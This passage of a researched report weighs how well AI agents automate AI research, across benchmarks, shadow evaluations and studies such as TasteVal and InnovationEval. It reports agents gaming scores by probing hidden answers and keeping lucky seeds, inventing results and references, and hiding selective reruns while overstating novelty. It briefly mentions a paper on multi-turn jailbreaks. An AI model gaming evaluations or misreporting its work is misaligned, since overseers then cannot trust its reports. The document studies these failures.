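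Nine agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, worked for five days and shared their findings, spending 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The human score is a useful baseline but not a direct comparison, because the people tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. People also gave each agent a different broad direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse.

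Wen and colleagues use this result to question whether research taste is necessary. They suggest that if only a method's score matters, trying a wide variety of methods may work as well as having good judgment about which to try. Their result gives this some support, but only for problems where each attempt takes few resources and the score is reliable.

The score was not always trustworthy. Some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others repeated training from many random starting points and kept the run that scored highest by luck. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, agents found others.

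The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, and Anthropic says it scored double the human baseline on coding. The second-best worked on mathematics but made coding results worse. The original experiments used very small models, so the researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they set up this test poorly, and they tried only one simple way of obtaining the signal that the method needs. The method may still work at scale, but the record score on small models had not yet led to a useful improvement in a large one.

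A later experiment did better. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, and the methods it found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it developed them on. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's usual training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

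This makes the failure on Sonnet 4 look less like a general limit. But the scores come from benchmarks and simulated conversations, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training. The agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used the same one. Anthropic presents the results as a sign that automated alignment training could soon become practical, which suggests that Anthropic has not yet replaced its usual procedure.

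### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

OpenAI has described an agent doing a job the company needed done anyway. At the July 2026 livestream launch of its GPT-5.6 models, it said the largest, Sol, had post-trained a smaller one, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short, rather vague prompt. Sol had to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close."

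Two days after the launch, another OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, gave a more modest account. Liu said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's post-training, and that Sol had to adapt them to the smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, but still called it "a huge deal."

In Liu's version, the automation was useful but left out most of the research, because people had already worked out the recipe and Sol had to make it work under new conditions. OpenAI released Luna to customers, so if the released version came from this run, the work went into a product.

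The public evidence is limited. OpenAI showed a partly blacked-out prompt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that its 81-page system card (the company's report on the models' abilities and risks) does not mention Sol's part in training Luna. Neither does the text of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The claim may still be true, but without a record of the run, outsiders cannot tell how often people stepped in.

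The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit Liu's account better than Shi's. On a shortened version of PostTrainBench, Sol closed about half of the gap between untuned models and their developers' tuned versions. OpenAI concluded that its models did not yet reliably design and carry out complete post-training recipes across different models and goals. On a NanoGPT task with one GPU, Sol cut the training time by about 10%, while the best human solution cut it by 72%. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

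### Proofs of famous conjectures

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it much harder to believe that AI can recombine known methods but cannot invent new ones. It would be reasonable to suspect this if the AI research cases were the only evidence.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article, reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force, producing infinite speeds. In October, the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is extremely hard for a computer. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,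 released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

All three are major results even if they never help anyone train a model. They also required new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

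The AI's share of the invention varies. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute makes the Unique Games proof the better example of AI finding a new approach, though it does not affect whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct.

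The proofs also test more than the ability to raise a score, because a half-finished proof usually has no number showing how close it is to completion. Whoever is working on it has to choose which intermediate results to aim for and when to give up on an approach. Critics say agents cannot make similar choices in AI research.

The big difference is that each finished proof is in a form that a computer can check step by step. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully, but experts could still certify it the next day. Automatic checking also makes it practical to use enormous numbers of agents, because nobody has to read the failed attempts. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of continuous work.

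AI research rarely has anything as reliable as a proof checker. People had also chosen these conjectures long before, and everybody agreed on what would count as an answer. The proofs therefore show that AI can invent when it has a clear goal and an exact test, but not how well it does without either.

### Sorting the cases

The three versions of the charge were that the output is useless, that it helps in the wrong place, and that success is weak evidence of the ability to do research.

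| Case | Is the output useful? | Does it relieve a bottleneck in AI research? | What does it show about research ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Yes, for small models | Unknown for large models | Agents can find small gains through many cheap trials |
| AI results in the NanoGPT speedrun | Mostly within the contest | Unknown; Muon, which did spread, was a human invention | The best models show some experimental taste |
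| AlphaEvolve | Yes, Google uses it in production | Yes, to some extent, by freeing computing power | AI can improve programs once people define the score |
| Automated alignment research | Potentially; later methods worked on a large model | Possibly, since Wen and colleagues say alignment work lacks researchers | Agents can devise and test methods for a given goal |
| Sol's training of Luna | Yes, if it produced the released model | It saved researchers' time | AI can adapt and run a recipe that people designed |
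| Mathematical proofs | Yes, as mathematics | Not directly | AI can invent when an exact checker exists |

The AI records in the NanoGPT speedrun come closest to deserving the criticism that such results are useless, because few people need to train that particular model a little faster. The task itself deserves this criticism less, since the same contest produced the Muon optimizer.

None of the three versions of the charge applies to AlphaEvolve as long as Google claims only that AI makes its systems more efficient. The charge doesn't apply to the training of Luna either, because Liu describes it as a fairly routine job with an obvious use, almost the opposite of a hard but useless task. The evidence version could apply only if somebody took Luna's training as a sign that an automated researcher is close.

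The bottleneck charge applies most strongly to the proofs, since proving the Riemann hypothesis does not produce a better model. The proofs are also the strongest reply in this group to the evidence charge, because they show a kind of invention that AI has mostly failed to show on the scored AI research tasks. They are evidence that AI can do more than tune what people have already found, though a critic can still object that AI research, unlike mathematics, lacks an exact checker.

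## Whole research projects graded by experts

A computer can check a proof line by line, but usually only human readers judge a finished AI research paper. Developers of automated research systems first turned to peer review, in which other researchers advise a conference on which papers to accept. Later studies used graders who had worked on the same question, or gave graders the code as well as the paper. Graders with more information found more serious faults.

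### Peer review

In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. A year later Sakana submitted three papers written by a second version for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepts about 32%.

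Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard when ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. The paper describes an automated method for persuading a chatbot to break its safety rules over several messages. However, people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

An acceptance shows that an AI-written paper can satisfy reviewers, but reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues use these experiments to argue against relying on peer review. They report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

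These two figures are consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers, with only 12 papers in common. Each committee then accepts 12 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 24. They agree on the other 76, but mostly because both reject 64 of them.

Luck matters more if a developer can submit many papers. If each AI paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in, and doesn't have to disclose the rejections. Sakana did disclose that it entered three papers, one of which was accepted, but three papers are too few to show how reliable the system is.

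Reviewers also have little time. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and they may not be experts on the question. A reviewer who assumes that the authors ran the experiments will miss invented results.

### What the code and logs reveal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared AI-written papers with the work behind them. They built a simple scaffold called ResearchArena and used it to run three coding agents in 13 fields of computer science, from computer vision to operating systems. Each agent received the name of a field and short guidelines on good research practice, then chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each agent made three attempts per field, and together they produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

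An automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript seems to do poorly at separating the papers ICLR accepted in 2025 from those it rejected. On its ten-point scale, the accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, with papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in between at 5.45. Human reviewers had scored the same accepted and rejected papers 1.52 points apart, about six times the automatic reviewer's gap. In its written reviews, the automatic reviewer also favored accepting 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

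The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each one by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
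| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared once the reviewers could see the code. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex rarely did this, but it often tested an idea on one small dataset and called the paper a pilot study. An agent can therefore report its experiments accurately and still run too few to support a conclusion. More powerful chips did not improve Codex's scores, so a lack of hardware does not seem to explain why its experiments were so limited.

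Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers is good enough for a top conference. This conclusion is weaker evidence than the counts of mismatched results, because the researchers mainly checked whether the numbers matched and the references existed, and left novelty to the AI reviewers. The reviewers with access to the code were the same three agents that wrote the papers, and they too were more generous than people.

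### Two shadow evaluations

For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, so an agent could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. One paper was about the alarm for models that make predictions from tables. The other was about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

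The researchers wrote their question for the agent without hinting at promising methods. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for renting GPUs. The research team stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft. The original authors then graded the papers on a conference review form.

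| | Personality traits | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

These are the two lowest overall grades on the form, and the reviewers described basic errors. Rejection alone would be weak evidence of poor quality, since good conferences also reject most human-written papers.

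In the alarm project, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that they gave no advantage, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, confirmed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called the broader conclusion "a huge leap." The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that ignores the model's internals. It scored 0.76 on artificially distorted data but only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

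In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait partly by counting cheerful words from a set list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this may be circular, because a model that has learned to repeat cheerful words will score well whether or not its personality has changed in any deeper way. The five main traits also looked hand-picked, and the results did not hold when the agent expanded the set to ten.

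The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their rented machines and produced complete papers. The scaffold bug was the only technical obstacle they could not overcome. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. The group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

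Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each agent produced minor findings of interest. In the personality project, for instance, training a model to imitate only the style of a misbehaving AI did not make the model misbehave more generally, which Africa had not expected.

### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents failed partly because they had poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. They usually started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

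The agents were also uncreative when a research design ran into trouble. A referee subagent never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the faults the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

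This suggests that AI may be better at criticizing research than at doing it. That would matter for training, because a reliable AI judge could supply the feedback that open-ended work lacks. But two bad papers cannot establish this, since a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools and barely separated accepted from rejected papers in ResearchArena.

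A third problem was that agents struggled to backtrack. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but agents rarely used subagents this way. The assignment may have made this worse, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth writing up.

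Both agents managed their resources badly, spending less than half of their model credits. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they have learned from human writing how much people can do.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection. One agent never used the $60 credit it had received for the best outside reviewing tool. These failures are much less interesting than poor judgment and probably easier to fix.

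### How far the shadow evaluations generalize

Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, thinks the agents needed more guardrails and that a stricter scaffold could easily have solved some of the problems. Lu's objection appears in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. The experiment's design supports this objection. The scaffold was supposed to make the agents explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive this requirement by rating the exploration as sufficient, and a stricter scaffold could simply enforce the rule.

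It is less clear that a scaffold could supply judgment about which data would settle a question. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after some pilot runs, it rewrote large parts of the instructions based on a single example. This was the same overreaction to thin evidence that it was meant to correct. They also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

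Sol made many of the same mistakes. It ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new, though it tested its ideas on a real dataset that had shifted over time or between groups, which the first agent had mostly avoided. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that trying out hypotheses and had little left when it finally had one to test properly. The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in one scaffold or model explains the results, but it covered only one of the two papers.

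The graders are another possible source of error because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment outside the formal criticism, Africa wrote that the AI paper "basically misses the point of our paper," which might not matter to a reader with no competing paper. The core team also acknowledges that several of its members publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team recruited coauthors with other views and released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check them. The circular measurement and the page limit don't depend on anyone's preferences, though.

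The small sample is harder to overcome, because we cannot estimate from two papers how often an agent would succeed. Both questions also required an original contribution, and agents might do better on more incremental questions, which could make up much of a company's research. People supplied the questions, so the study did not test whether an AI can find questions worth asking.

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample but a cruder measure. They took 152 papers that ICLR 2026 had selected for talks and split each into separate tests. In one test, an agent received a paper's references and general topic and had to propose a research idea. A language model then checked which elements of the human researchers' idea appeared in the agent's proposal.

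Even the best proposal for each paper fully matched only 42% of the points about the research problem and 12% of the points about the method. Most proposals combined elements from the papers the agent had read. Agents that were given the human idea and asked to plan experiments for it scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. They often defaulted to popular models and standard measures.

A low score here does not mean bad research, because an agent might have a different idea that is just as good. Si and colleagues also used an old model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the main tests because newer ones might have seen the papers. Their finding may still be consistent with the shadow evaluations, where graders recognized the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own. Those graders were comparing early ideas with early ideas, while ICLR papers contain the ideas that survived months of work. Human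 researchers may start with ideas much like an AI's and then improve them more.

### Rediscovering a training method

A grader's taste matters less if the open question has a measurable answer. InnovationEval takes this approach. Owen and Bye asked models to match a recent human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

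Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access, and nobody told them what kind of idea to look for. A program could measure a trained model's performance, but people then examined how the agent had achieved it and whether the method was new.

Only Sol's method, not Fable 5's, improved the results, apparently by copying older techniques that Sol had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's would score 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower, and a laboratory could have used the extra time to train longer with another method. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate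 part of Sol's work, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or a score of 51.5 in the same example.

Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, whose scores differ by chance. If chance typically moves a score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

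The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described at length mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models had drawn on in their own reasoning. A reader would have thought that the models had invented something useful, even though the individual statements were not exactly false.

InnovationEval covers only one innovation, and another might be much easier or harder to find. SDPO is also a success that its inventors chose to publish, whereas many human projects with the same resources find nothing comparable. To judge how poor 15% is, we would need to know what several human teams achieve from the same starting point. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models could do inside the company. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced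 AI research, and that limit may have applied in InnovationEval too.

### When the models knew the method

By the time Owen and Bye finished, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The task could no longer test whether these models could come up with the idea, but it could still test whether they could make it work.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its report did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. It then presented another change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to its score. Fable 5 also attempted the task with access to the paper's text. None of the models matched the original result.

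Here the models had the idea and still could not get its full benefit, which is why Owen and Bye see carrying out ideas as a remaining bottleneck. This complicates the conclusion that AI can do the engineering and lacks only ideas and judgment. Part of the difficulty may be practical judgment, such as deciding whether to look for a bug, change the settings or give up when a method that should work gives bad results. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that its inventors had already shown to work, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on ideas after small tests.

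Agents did far better in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors than in InnovationEval, but people gave them starting directions and they could have their work scored without limit. In InnovationEval, a model had to find its own direction and test it with limited GPU time. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison can't show which condition mattered most.

### Misleading reports and the cost of checking

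The studies differ on how often agents mislead people. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat in either main run. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Sol was also honest in the repeat, where it recorded its hypotheses and reported a negative result, but it concealed its selective reruns in InnovationEval.

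One possible reason is that InnovationEval rewarded a higher score, which an agent could get by luck, while the shadow evaluations rewarded a paper that would convince a referee. The differences between the agents in ResearchArena suggest the model and its scaffold matter too. Honesty in one setting is therefore poor evidence that an agent will report reliably in another.

All three studies found that a paper's polish is a poor guide to the quality of the research, and that judging that quality took a lot of human work. The ResearchArena team read code and logs for 117 papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that its team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of the shadow evaluations. Owen and Bye had to check each claimed improvement in InnovationEval themselves.

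Checking the papers could use up much of the time that automation saves. Suppose one AI paper in 20 contains a useful result, and an expert needs two days to check each paper. Finding each useful result then takes 40 days of expert time, however little the papers cost to write. Some of the checking is easy to automate, such as confirming that the numbers in a paper match the logs. It is harder to automate the judgment that four failed signals do not rule out a fifth, or that a supposedly new method is an old one described differently.

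A company could reduce this cost by asking agents for individual experiments and checking those as they finish.

### Tests of newer models

AI companies have released several stronger models since the shadow evaluations, and these could well do better. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the tests on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 with reasoning off wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the experts. Turning reasoning on improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the same basic failures remained.

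Repeating InnovationEval is harder, because a published discovery stops being a fair test once models have learned about it. Each new version needs a new discovery, so scores are hard to compare over time. Owen and Bye plan more tests of this kind and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Shadow evaluations can avoid the problem by using a steady supply of unpublished papers, as long as enough authors will spend days grading.

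The closest published tests of newer models cover office work as well as research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own organization, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that none of six models met its standard for an employee, not even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of general capabilities. Because the tasks are so varied, these results do not show whether a model could now pass a shadow evaluation.

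AI did much better in the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, which measures judgment separately from coding.

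## Tests of research judgment on its own

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure the judgment that critics say AI lacks. Models did less well on several other 2026 tests of judgment, partly because those tests define good judgment differently.

### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. The coding agent, called the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not suggest what to try next or explain why something worked. If a description leaves out something important, a monitoring model sends it back so that the Coder doesn't make research decisions.

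Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published an unused example. It provides about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Researcher selects 500 million tokens to train a small model, which is then tested on predicting good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, although the collection contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would mean using all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether so much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which of these questions to test first.

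Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours overall. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. It sees each submission's score on one dataset, but the final grade comes from a separate, hidden dataset.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, at least two per task. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The expert baseline was the best human attempt at each task, a higher standard than the average expert.

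### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs}}$$

An expert's run and a model's run rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each takes to reach the weaker run's final score. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is $40/20=2$. OpenAI's o1 is weaker than the expert and has a multiplier of 0.07, which means an expert would need about 7% of the 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match the score o1 reached in 40.

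Jaffe and Sherburn also report how good the final result is, regardless of how quickly the Researcher reached it. On this second scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
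| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts even at the low end of its interval. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so those models may be no better than the best expert. The uncertainty comes mostly from having only eight tasks, because a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert run cost $9,123, including salary.

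The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, because errors tend to shift all the multipliers in the same direction. The fast trend remained when they varied their method, but it covers less than a year.

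Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress slows within a run. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. It has time for one more doubling, so it ends at 1.1. A model with a multiplier of 8 ends at 1.3. The second model is four times as efficient as the first, but its final score is only 18% higher. Opus 5.5's real results look similar, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a final score of 1.14.

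Efficiency matters most to a laboratory short of chips. The final score is a better measure of whether AI finds solutions far beyond what people find, and it has improved much more slowly. The multiplier can also make a small advantage look large. If an expert's score hardly rises in the second half of a run, a slightly better model may pass that score in half the time. Because TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't imply that a company could manage with half its chips.

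The division between Researcher and Coder does not seem to hold models back. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs at once, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from 0.84 with the jobs separate. One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 thought that writing the code was part of understanding an idea, but on these tasks the model did not noticeably benefit from writing the code itself.

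Some of what people call taste may be a matter of effort, since thinking for longer seemed to help. The multiplier of Opus 5 rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, Opus 5 had to keep generating text while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. This seemed to make it a further 1.4 times as efficient, approximately, though the difference could be due to chance.

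### What TasteVal's models did badly or did not have to do

The experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training with a different random starting point, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check this. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually tested one change at a time. Fable 5.1 seldom stopped an experiment because the idea was failing. The best experts canceled more than five experiments per attempt on average, and Fable 5.1 canceled fewer than one.

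Models were also only moderately good at predicting results. Each model read the description of an experiment and the earlier scores from the same run, then predicted the next score. The simplest strategy is to predict no change, and even the most accurate prediction possible has some error because some variation is random. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half of the gap between the two. If the trend since 2024 continues, models will close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn fit this improvement with one smooth curve, so better prediction may not have caused the compute multiplier to accelerate in December 2025.

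They then looked for original ideas. Claude Fable 5 searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- **Composed:** combines published parts in a way that nobody has published as a whole.
- **Modified:** changes the structure of at least one published part.
- **Invented:** contains at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

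None of the 540 submissions counted as "invented", nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions from the better runs were "composed", and "modified" submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human submissions were much the same, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none of the experts invented anything either. On these tasks, skillfully combining known methods is enough to match the best expert. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models are less inventive than people, or whether a model could invent something like the Transformer. InnovationEval set a higher standard for inventiveness by comparing models with a successful human invention, and the models fell far short.

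In the most revealing experiment, the Researcher lost access to the validation data and all feedback on its score for four tasks, and knew only that someone would grade the final result. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, so both roughly halved. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts still had access to the score.

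When the score was hidden, the models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good measure of success is part of open-ended research, and the newer model was visibly better at it. The drops were similar for both models, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden, although two models are very little evidence for a trend.

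Nobody had to choose a problem in either version. Jaffe and Sherburn also selected tasks with little random variation that usually take less than ten minutes to score and need only one GPU. They rate the tasks at 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, about twice the average for METR's own tasks, but acknowledge that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

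### Predicting which work will succeed

A test that uses finished research doesn't require new experiments. In *TastyBench*, a model compares pairs of research ideas and picks the one to pursue in each pair. These choices are turned into a ranking, which is compared with how quickly the original papers gathered citations. The final set contained 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when prompted to predict citations. No people took the test, so it doesn't show that the models were worse than people. Citations may also depend on a research group's fame or computing power.

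Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got far better results with much more data in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They formed about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the more cited paper in each pair. An answer counted only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from 70% to 83%. It also scored 83% on papers published after its training examples. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the main test without the special training.

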